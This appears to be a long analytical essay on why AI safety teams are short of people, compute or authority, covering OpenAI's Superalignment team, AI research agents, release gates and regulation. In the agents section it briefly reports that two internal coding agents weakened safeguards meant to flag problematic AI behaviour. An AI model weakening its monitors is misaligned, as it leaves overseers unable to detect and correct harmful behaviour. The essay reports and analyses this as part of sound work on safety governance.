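Responsible-AI staff work on issues such as fairness, privacy and transparency in AI products, so many of them are safety staff in the wide sense. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people about this work. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

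Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and even keen to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and leadership judged those managers by launches. One interviewee recalled a typical answer from product teams: "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when any serious change would delay the release.

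The interviewees' accounts of measurement closely match Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Product teams had quarterly targets for measures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable number. An intern described having to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a product unrestricted than by restricting it, and never saw evidence strong enough to do so. When ethics staff recommended tools for testing fairness, some engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80 or 85 percent, but often there was no clear answer.

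Frequent reorganisations further weakened ethics staff, who had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships that they lost whenever teams changed. One intern had three bosses in three months. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected that he would have to stop a launch or blow the whistle, with nothing to protect him.

Ali and colleagues conclude that employees risk their promotions if they investigate an ethical concern instead of meeting a deadline. This is plausible, but they had no promotion records to check it against. They also asked ten product managers whether they had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company, and only one of the six who replied had.

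*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a much larger review, supports the general picture. It covers 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who do responsible AI work. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Some describe severely understaffed teams and companies that assign their engineers to building models first. Even senior people responsible for this work often spend their hiring budgets on product and model development instead.

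In several studies in the review, practitioners said that many colleagues avoided responsible-AI work and chose projects with more resources. Understaffing can therefore get worse over time, because a team short of time and people has trouble attracting more. Those who stay often take on work beyond their formal role, which the studies link to burnout. Companies that rely on a sense of mission to fill safety jobs may burn out their most committed employees.

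Measurement can also support safety work. Deng and colleagues describe companies that made good documentation of model evaluations part of some employees' performance targets, which kept them at a laborious task that others had neglected. But practitioners worried that documentation would turn into box-ticking. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts both, since a target for documents rewards employees for writing them whether or not anyone has thought hard about the risks.

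Most of the research consists of interviews, often with people who would benefit from bigger budgets, and only two of the 161 papers report controlled experiments. The interviews are better evidence of how neglect happens than of how common it is, so the 120 studies don't show that three quarters of companies neglect this work. Deng and colleagues found some improvement in 2024 and 2025, as companies created more dedicated jobs.

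### Whether the findings apply to frontier safety teams

Ali and colleagues' interviews probably apply best to people who test models or build safeguards, because they also work to a launch date. David Robinson's complaint that OpenAI sprints from one launch to the next resembles what the interviewees said. OpenAI has also reorganised its safety teams repeatedly. Alignment researchers who study future models are further from any particular launch, so deadlines should affect them less, but their results are harder to measure.

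Frontier safety staff may have more authority than the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, most of whom could only try to persuade others. Frontier companies have published rules that require tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI shelved an Astra model that failed its safety tests. A tester whose result can stop a release doesn't need to be on good terms with every product manager. The rules are less help to staff whose concerns fall outside the required tests.

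Protection for people who raise such concerns varies widely between companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety rules of 12 companies. Eight got 10 percent or less for encouraging employees to speak up, while Anthropic was among the strongest. These scores measure written commitments and may reflect little of daily life in a company. xAI got 75 percent for its promise to protect whistleblowers, yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

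Interviews with frontier researchers about pay, promotion and transfers would be much better evidence, and they seem feasible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on anonymous interviews from August and September 2025 with at least eleven current or former research scientists from frontier companies about how AI might automate research. A similar study could ask safety and capability researchers what their last promotion was for, and whether they had ever turned down a better-paid job in the other area.

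## Whether safety teams lack people, computing power or authority

A researcher who accepts lower pay to work on safety may still get little done, because large experiments need chips that someone else controls and executives can ignore warnings about a dangerous model. Some critics of AI companies therefore think safety teams lack computing power and authority more than they lack people, and their best example is OpenAI's Superalignment team.

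### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. People who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* said the team never received anything close to that amount. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between the quarterly budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

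The promise was vague enough to cover very different amounts. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 percent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. It also covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its value would shrink as the company bought more chips. Suppose OpenAI's total compute doubled every year:

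| Year | 20% of the 2023 compute each year, as a share of that year's total | 5% of the 2023 compute each year, as a share of that year's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

On a stingy reading, OpenAI could thus have kept its promise while giving the team less than 1 percent of its chips by the fourth year. The team actually got 1 to 2 percent, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation. That is well below what even the stingy reading required in the first year, the only year the team had. When OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, it was still on schedule only if it had planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

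Five of Kahn's sources said getting compute became harder after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's co-leader, voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned. Another source said the difficulty began earlier. Several thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about compute. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

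When Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman responded publicly that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn takes this to mean more work on models in development and less on theories about future ones. OpenAI's leaders may have believed that other safety work was a better use of the chips. But the team had no authority to make them either keep the promise or explain why they had changed their minds, and this was part of the reason it lacked computing power.

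### What more people add when compute is fixed

The team had about 25 members at the end. Whether hiring more would have helped depends on how well people can substitute for computing power. OpenAI has some evidence on this from a survey for its November 2026 report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which asked researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its headcount, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

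If researchers would find those two losses equally bad, a simple formula that roughly fits their answers is

output = people^0.4 × compute^0.6.

Losing 40 percent of the people would reduce output by nearly a fifth, as would losing 30 percent of the compute. The exponents are only a rough guide because the question was hypothetical and covered research in general rather than safety research.

Suppose a team has 30 researchers and a fixed number of chips. The middle column below uses the formula. The last column assumes instead that each researcher needs a set amount of compute to do anything useful, and that the team now has exactly enough for all 30.

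| Change | Gain if people can partly replace compute | Gain if each researcher needs a set amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more researchers | 12% | 0% |
| A third more compute | 19% | 0% |
| Both | 33% | 33% |

Adding ten people makes the team a third larger but raises its output by only about an eighth. The actual loss from sharing chips probably varies by project. Designing a test on paper takes few chips, but extra colleagues can't make up for a shortage of chips when a researcher needs to train several versions of a large model and compare them.

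If the Superalignment team was supposed to get 20 percent of OpenAI's compute and got 2 percent, the formula implies that its output would have been about a quarter of what the same people could have produced with the promised amount. To make up the difference by hiring alone, the team would have had to grow from 25 people to about 790, which is more than the roughly 620 people the 2025 count found doing technical safety work worldwide.

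A company that already spends a lot on compute for each safety researcher may gain more by hiring another researcher than by buying more compute, and Anthropic may be in that position. Its compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, according to Gan's reading of its registration statement. If three quarters of that went to research, and safety took the same 6 percent of research compute as in the one week of July that Anthropic measured, safety work would have used about $250 million of compute in the quarter, or $1 billion a year.

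If Anthropic had 200 safety researchers, a number chosen only for illustration, each would have $5 million worth of compute a year. Paying them $1 million each would cost $200 million. Hiring 10 percent more researchers would cost $20 million and raise output by about 4 percent, while buying 10 percent more compute would cost $100 million and raise output by about 6 percent. Hiring would therefore add more than three times as much output per dollar. With 500 researchers, it would still add slightly more per dollar than compute.

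An outsider needs to know both a safety team's headcount and its computing power to tell which it lacks. A team of 25 with a tenth of the chips it expected needs more chips, while a team with millions of dollars of compute per person may need more people.

Including compute also raises the estimated cost of more safety research. The earlier estimate assumed a thousand extra researchers at $1 million a year each. If each also needed $5 million of compute a year, ten years of their work would cost $60 billion, or about $180 per American. To justify that cost, their work would have to lower each American's risk of death by 18 in a million instead of three. This is still a small reduction if the risk is anywhere near 1 percent. But if the risk is 1 in 100,000, or 10 in a million, even eliminating it would not justify the cost when only American lives count.

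### Where more safety compute could come from

A company that gives safety research more chips has to take them from customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two sources in a model of a single company under a regulator. The company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. As in Gan's model of competing companies, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning that people lose control of AI.

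Safety research in the model builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces all later danger. The danger at any moment is

(danger of having a model this capable + danger of making it more capable) × e^(−*S*).

When *S* grows by about 0.69, it halves the danger from then on. How fast it grows depends on the safety share:

learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%).

Half of the original learning continues regardless of the safety share, because the company learns from studying the models its customers use. The other half grows with the safety share, but with diminishing returns. Raising the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth.

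Gan then lets the regulator take 11.5 percent of the value customers would have received during the 18 months. The table shows the effect if capability research keeps its 50 percent throughout.

| Safety share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, then falling in steps to 5% | 51% |

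Spending the safety compute early helps because knowledge gained in the first months reduces the danger in every later month. Customers also lose less from early spending, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

Taking the compute from capability research also slows the company down, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. In Gan's main example, moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety reduces the danger by 25 percent more than moving the same amount from customers to safety. But customers then have to wait longer for better models. They also have to wait for the chips that capability research will no longer need after the 18 months of development.

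Whether it does less harm to take compute from customers or from capability research therefore depends on what happens to those chips once development ends. If customers could then use more than 63.5 percent of all compute, delay hurts them a lot, and taking compute from them now does less harm. Otherwise, slowing capability research does less harm. A regulator who wanted much more safety research would eventually have to slow capability research in either case, because each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last. At the 11.5 percent limit, though, allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point.

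All these figures depend on a model's assumptions. Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent, which assumes that safety research works well. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when development does. In a variant where it continues afterwards, a similar plan reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99.98 to 99.25 percent. If the risk starts at 25 percent instead of 75, the best plan paid for by customers lowers it to 14 percent. The reduction from 75 to 51 percent therefore supports using safety compute early if one accepts the rest of the model, but it is not a forecast of what more chips would achieve.

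The model also doesn't include researchers. Its diminishing returns could represent a staff that doesn't grow along with its chips, but tripling the safety share at once might do less than Gan assumes if nobody had planned experiments for the extra compute. A company that wants to use more compute on safety early therefore has to hire the researchers early too.

Gan uses company accounts to judge which source of compute for extra safety work is realistic. Anthropic spent at most 38 percent of its compute budget on paying customers in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. In Gan's model, once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research, whatever customers could do with the freed chips. The rest of Anthropic's 2026 budget, at least 73 percent, is above that level, but it also covers free users,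 internal use and safety research, so the share for capability research could be lower.

Epoch AI, which Gan also cites, estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. For Anthropic, it estimates about 60 percent in 2025. It puts Anthropic's total expenses that year at roughly $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Both companies thus have large sums for research, and safety gets a small part of Anthropic's. If research took the whole 73 percent in 2026 and safety took 6 percent of that, safety would have had about 4.4 percent of all compute, close to the 5 percent Gan assumes.

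Restricting capability research doesn't automatically move its chips to safety research. In August 2026 OpenAI limited work on its Astra model to more secure systems because of the model's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but that other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. If a company wants safety research to get the chips freed by slowing capability work, it has to assign them explicitly.

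### Research by AI agents

Companies can now use AI agents to do work they used to hire people for, which makes a shortage of people harder to distinguish from a shortage of computing power. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than the top salary Anthropic advertised for alignment scientists in March. The agents presumably cost OpenAI less than list price, but a safety researcher without an agent budget still lacks something comparable in value to a colleague.

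Agents complete many research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that their success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the increase may not come only from better models.

Agents' success also depends heavily on the task. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

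Some safety tasks are at least as easy to automate as capability tasks. An agent can try thousands of ways to get past a model's safeguards, run a standard set of tests overnight or search millions of conversations for signs of fraud. In each case a person can check a sample of the results.

A capability researcher's agent can also try a hundred changes to a training method and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Research on whether a model is deceiving its developers is harder to hand over to an agent because often nobody knows the right answer, which also makes the work hard to reward. For an earlier report, OpenAI could measure success only on tasks with a known outcome. If the November figures have the same limitation, they are least informative about the safety work that is hardest to check.

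The agents may also be untrustworthy. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. A researcher is likely to notice strange scores if an agent damages a benchmark script, but a damaged monitor may raise fewer alarms, which could be mistaken for an improvement. Safety teams that use agents need people to check for this, so automation saves them less labour.

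An example shows how this could affect staffing. Suppose agents make every task they can do ten times faster, and they can do 80 percent of capability work but only 50 percent of safety work. The tasks left to people limit the overall gain:

- Capability work becomes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08) = 3.6 times as fast.
- Safety work becomes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times as fast.

If a company kept the same people in the same jobs, capability research would then pull ahead. The company would need to roughly double its ratio of safety to capability researchers to keep the old balance. If the two percentages were swapped, safety research would gain instead. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and says it can't assume that safety will keep pace. Comparing agents' success at safety and capability tasks of similar length would be a good way to find out whether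 it does.

Some evidence already suggests that research is speeding up. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI caused much of the acceleration. If a safety team's own productivity stays the same, doubling the speed leaves it half as much time for each improvement in capability. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

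Abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR. If a new model passes all of a test that most models failed a year ago, the company may learn little about that model, and someone has to write a harder test.

OpenAI has responded partly by putting more effort into safety. Contributions to safety and alignment, which it counts in workweeks, rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. The measure is a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a record of hours, but the rise suggests that a company can quickly find more people for safety when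 its leaders want to.

### OpenAI's changing safety teams

Authority is harder to count than people or chips. One sign of it is whether a team survives when its leader leaves or the company's priorities change. OpenAI has dissolved three teams whose work concerned the dangers or wider effects of advanced AI:

| Team | Main task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI far more capable than people | Dissolved in May 2024, and about 25 people reassigned |
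| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Dissolved in October 2024, when its head left |
| Mission Alignment | Making sure that the company's work served its mission | Dissolved in February 2026, and its head became "chief futurist" |

When OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, it broke up a research programme that had already produced a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Dissolving AGI Readiness removed in-house advisers who could tell executives that they weren't prepared. Mission Alignment dealt more with the company's purpose than with technical safety. None of the three teams was responsible for approving releases, so dissolving them didn't remove a formal veto, but it did show other safety staff that their own teams might not last.

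The teams that test models were part of a different reorganisation, the July 2026 merger of safety and research under Mia Glaese. Stan notes that the company had now moved its safety organisation under a research leader twice in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke, who left as head of safety systems after the merger, had been responsible for alignment, training models to follow safety rules and testing for dangerous capabilities. The merger therefore affected people whose results are supposed to influence whether a model goes on sale.

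### Separate and embedded teams

Mark Chen makes a practical case for involving safety staff early. Another argument for putting them under a research leader is that a joint head of research and safety can give chips to a safety project without having to persuade a rival department. Superalignment was a separate team with a public promise of compute, yet it lost the dispute over chips. If the joint head cares about safety, an embedded team could get more chips than an independent one.

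The disadvantage of putting one executive in charge of both teams is that this person is also responsible for finishing the next model. Suppose testers want three more weeks and the training team wants to launch on Monday. If the teams report to different executives of equal rank, those two have to argue it out, and the dispute may reach the chief executive or the board. A single executive may settle it in a short meeting that nobody outside the department hears about. Even a conscientious leader may not notice how often they put the schedule ahead of testing.

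If developers see a separate safety team as outsiders who cause delays, they may stop sharing information with it, and the team's independence is of little use without that information.

Authority can matter more than another round of hiring. In a rough example, a safety team spots 80 percent of dangerous flaws before release and executives act on half of its warnings, so the company fixes 40 percent of the flaws. Adding an equally good, independent team would raise the share spotted to 96 percent, but the company would still fix only 48 percent. If executives instead acted on 90 percent of warnings, the company would fix 72 percent with the original team alone.

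Giving a safety team more authority also means that its false alarms delay more releases. If the team wrongly objects to two safe models a year, the company would delay an average of about 1.8 of them instead of one. The extra delays would bother OpenAI's customers, but they are minor compared with releasing flawed models if the flaws are as serious as the companies say they could be. More staff could reduce these delays by checking each warning before it reaches executives. Extra staff are therefore more useful alongside extra authority, and vice versa, although a company that usually ignores warnings should start with authority.

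The best arrangement probably depends on the task, and one company can use more than one. People who design safer training methods need to work with the developers every day. The person who decides whether the result is safe enough should report to a different boss from the developers, because that person's job is to judge the developers' work.

### Evidence from banks and the space shuttle

Banks face a similar choice. Traders and lenders bring in revenue, while risk managers may have to tell them to stop. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) studied large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether they were among the bank's five best-paid people, how their pay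 compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was.

None of these measures counts the people in the risk department. Yet banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, a lower risk of extreme losses and better returns during it. Over the whole period, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

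Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid bad loans, in which case the officers deserve less of the credit. Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for this statistically, but nobody assigned risk officers to banks at random. Bank risk officers can also point to long records of past losses, while an AI safety lead may be warning about something that has never happened. Formal authority therefore matters more for the safety lead, who can't rely on evidence alone to win the argument.

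NASA had plenty of safety staff when the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) blamed NASA's organisation and culture as well as the foam. It found that safety staff were present but hardly influenced the discussion, and that they were funded by the programme they were supposed to check.

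The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and alone decide on any exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. Programme managers could no longer approve their own exceptions to keep a launch on time. At an AI company, a similar authority would prevent research leaders from waiving a failed safety test on their own model.

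The investigation examined one disaster in detail, so it can't show how often organisations with the same structure avoid one. NASA had also cut its shuttle workforce in the years before the accident, which may have made matters worse. But the engineers had already recognised the possible danger and knew which pictures they wanted, so more engineers asking the same managers might well have got the same answer. The bank study can't show how individual decisions went wrong, but it compares many organisations and also finds that the standing of risk staff matters. Together, the two studies make a good case for asking who safety staff report to and who pays for their work before asking how many there are.

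### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the risks of new models, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its board, led by Zico Kolter, authority to delay a release over safety concerns. Because its members don't run the company's research, the committee is closer to what the Columbia board recommended. But they are part-time directors, so they depend on employees to tell them when something is wrong.

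Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy left the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the trust that helps choose its members. The company has since rewritten the policy and weakened its pledge to pause. According to Gan, Anthropic says in its registration statement that it has delayed releases, or limited who could use a new model at first, so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's leaders, rather than its testers, held this power and have evidently been willing to use it at times.

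The Future of Life Institute couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives, and it recommends appointing an executive risk officer. At xAI, it found no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, so the company could identify a serious danger and still launch the model without breaking its own rules.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they agreed that internal teams would make sure their controls work, independent auditors would assess those controls, and a board committee would oversee the results. This could let bad news reach the board without going through the executives in charge of research. But the accord doesn't reserve any compute for safety research, so a team could have the board's attention and still lack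 the chips to find out whether a model is dangerous.

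## Which incentives would change the allocation

A safety team can be too small because competitors are moving quickly, because its results are hard to measure, or because executives can ignore it. A useful way to judge a proposed remedy is to ask how it would change the way a manager fills one open position, and how the company could appear to comply without doing so.

### Minimum shares for safety

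A manager who wants another safety researcher normally has to show that the post is worth more than a capability post. A floor, meaning a minimum share of staff or compute for safety, removes that requirement. It also makes capability work more expensive. If safety staff must make up at least 20 percent of researchers, a company already at that minimum has to hire one safety researcher for every four capability researchers it adds.

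Bengio and colleagues proposed that companies spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, which would set a floor for safety work if anyone enforced it. The closest thing to a trial was OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team, which failed partly because nobody had defined what the team was owed. Even if a floor were precisely defined, companies could easily evade it by relabelling capability work as safety work.

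Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Of these, 100 work on safety, 150 train models to follow instructions and 750 do other capability work. A new rule requires 20 percent of its researchers to work on safety.

| What the company does | Reported safety share | Safety researchers, by the old definition |
|---|---|---|
| Moves 100 capability researchers to safety | 20% | 200 |
| Calls 100 of the instruction-following researchers "safety staff" | 20% | 100 |
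| Renames 500 capability researchers "product engineers" | 20% | 100 |
| Hires 125 beginners for safety posts | 20% | 225 |

The two renamings take almost no effort and change nobody's work. An auditor could catch them by applying last year's definitions to this year's staff. But people can reasonably disagree about some relabelling. If the auditor accepts that training models to follow instructions is half safety work, the team doing it adds 75 full-time equivalents to the safety count, and the company has to move only 25 people.

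Compute floors are somewhat easier to check, because computer logs record which jobs ran on which chips, but not why. At a company where safety takes 6 percent of research compute, as it did at Anthropic in one week of July 2026, leaders could meet a 20 percent floor by reclassifying as safety work training runs that use another 14 percent. A safety team with a guaranteed share might also run unimportant experiments at the end of a quarter to avoid losing it.

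A floor with fixed definitions probably does more to protect a safety team from cuts than to make a reluctant company build one. Willing leaders can also act without a floor. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety while the company delays its next model. That is about 2 percent of the 5,300 people the company employed in September. Whether this is a lasting change depends on what those people did before and whether they still work on safety after the launch.

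### Pay and promotion

Microsoft offers a precedent for tying executives' pay to preventing harm. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into the email accounts of senior American officials through Microsoft's systems, and a government review board blamed the company's security culture. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June 2024 that a third of the individual-performance part of each top executive's bonus would depend only on security. By September, Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on its security programme.

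Good security work, like good AI safety work, mostly prevents losses that nobody sees. Tying executives' bonuses to security gives them a reason to lend engineers to the security team instead of keeping them for the next product. Microsoft did this, but it also had angry government customers, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told all staff to put security first, so it is impossible to say how many engineers moved because of the bonuses.

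The money involved was also small. In the year before the change, Nadella earned about $79 million, only about $5 million of it as a cash bonus. If half of a bonus that size depended on individual performance, security would determine about 1 percent of his pay. The bonuses may have worked more as a signal of what the board wanted than as a financial incentive.

An AI company could tie executives' pay to safety, but it would need a way to measure safety. Executives who lose money for every reported incident have a reason to discourage reports. Bonuses for meeting safety targets give them a reason to set easy targets, or to choose tests on which bigger models do better even without more safety work.

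The multitask model predicts that rewards for researchers will improve safety more if the company can measure safety work better. One way to measure it is to train several versions of a model, deliberately giving each a hidden fault such as a tendency to lie about one subject, and see which testers find the faults.

Suppose half of all testers are good and find 80 percent of planted flaws, while the other half are mediocre and find 50 percent. A tester who finds eight out of ten then has an 87 percent chance of being good. In the earlier example, ten years without an accident raised that chance only from 50 to about 52.5 percent. Managers could use these test results to promote good testers within months, and the testers could show them to other employers.

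Companies could cheat here too, by planting flaws that are easy to find. Testers might also become skilled at spotting planted flaws and neglect the kinds that arise by accident. An outside organisation that designed the flaws and changed them often would reduce both problems.

### Rotation and recruitment

Some capability researchers might try safety work if they were guaranteed their old jobs back. A rotation scheme would have every researcher do safety work for a while. Suppose the 900 researchers outside safety in the relabelling example each spent six months on safety every five years. At any time, 90 of them would be on a safety team. If each needed two months to learn the work, together they would contribute as much as 60 trained people. If supervising each of the 90 also took a tenth of an experienced colleague's time, the net contribution would fall to 51 people, about half of what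 the company's 100 permanent safety researchers provide.

Rotation also helps companies measure safety work, because capability managers who have done it can judge it better when deciding promotions. The evidence that researchers can switch is encouraging but thin. OpenAI increased its safety effort in 2026 partly through transfers, and Anthropic is now trying the same, but a transfer doesn't guarantee useful results.

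A capability manager could evade the rotation scheme by sending the researchers the team would miss least, or by expecting them to keep up with their old projects in the evenings. Letting the safety team choose its visitors would help. Rotation is a bad idea for the people who approve releases, though, because a reviewer due back on the pretraining team in three months would be judging the work of a future boss.

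Job candidates can put pressure on AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking people who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. According to Amodei, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. If candidates asked about the size and computing budget of safety teams, companies might compete on those.

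Amodei has an interest in believing this, since it justifies Anthropic's strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. Companies could also respond by writing an attractive policy document instead of adding staff. Candidates would learn more by asking how many people had joined and left the team in the past year.

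### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that a model may not go further until a safety review is complete. It differs from a floor because it can make hiring safety staff profitable: the sooner they finish, the sooner the company can sell the model. An example using Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of the amounts. Only the first of these figures is real:

- Revenue stays at its level in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz gives as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week.
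- A new model adds 5 percent to revenue from the day it goes on sale, and the company never recovers sales lost to a delay.
- A reviewer costs $2 million a year, including compute.

Five percent of weekly revenue is about $65 million, so each day of delay costs about $9 million in revenue. By that measure, a reviewer who shortens the delay by one day a year more than pays for themselves. At the 11 percent operating margin that Mowshowitz also reports, a day would be worth only about $1 million in profit, and the reviewer would have to save two days a year. The true value of a day is probably between these figures, because many of the company's costs don't rise with sales.

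The example can also show how many reviewers the company would want. Assume that it releases one model a year, that reviewing it takes 600 days of work, and that reviewers can divide this work perfectly. Twenty reviewers would then finish in 30 days. Hiring more is profitable until there are 53, who would finish in a little over 11 days.

Now suppose that the company's leaders can waive the gate and that skipping the review raises the chance of an accident by five percentage points. As in the example of the ten testers, an accident costs the company $1 billion and everyone else $4 billion.

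| Choice | Lost sales | Extra reviewers | Company's expected accident loss | Total for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 20 reviewers and wait | $277 million | $0 | $0 | $277 million |
| Hire 33 more | $104 million | $66 million | $0 | $170 million |
| Waive the gate | $0 | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |

Hiring costs much less than waiting, but skipping the review costs even less. The leaders would therefore skip it and hire nobody, although outsiders would bear another $200 million in expected losses. Hiring would become the cheapest option only if the penalty for skipping the review exceeded $120 million.

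Company leaders often have the power to loosen their own safety commitments. Most of the big companies have already weakened their promises to pause development, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to stay in control of the company indefinitely through a special share. That would let them maintain a pause when other shareholders are impatient, but it would also leave few people who could stop them from ending one.

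A company can comply with a rule requiring safety review before release and still defeat the rule's purpose. It could split a new model into several small updates that each fall below the threshold for review, or use the model internally for months before calling it a release. It could also hire reviewers who work fast and find few flaws. If fixing a flaw delays a launch by ten days, the company loses $92 million in sales, so an executive in charge of the launch schedule shouldn't decide which reviewers get promoted.

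Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. If the launch also slipped by six weeks, the lost sales would be nearly $390 million under the example's assumptions. Moving 100 people to safety is cheap by comparison, provided they can help end the delay sooner. But Anthropic imposed the delay on itself and can end it whenever it likes.

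### Rules on resources and disclosure

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most advanced models. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, it already requires companies to give the people who manage severe risks the staff, money, information and computing power they need. It also calls for incentives and enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking.

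A head of safety who is short of people could use this commitment in a budget meeting. But it contains no number, so executives could describe almost any team as adequate, and regulators would have to show that it wasn't. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that companies can also choose another way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models only since 2 August 2026.

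Enforcement could be easier because so few companies are involved. The chapter's drafters assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. With so few, officials could compare the companies' staffing figures and ask the one with the smallest team to explain its size.

The EU already collects such figures for social media. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must regularly publish how many people they employ to moderate content in each EU language, and those people's qualifications. In May 2024 the Commission demanded details from X, formerly Twitter, after these reports showed that the company had cut its moderators by almost 20 percent in a few months and reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to 7.

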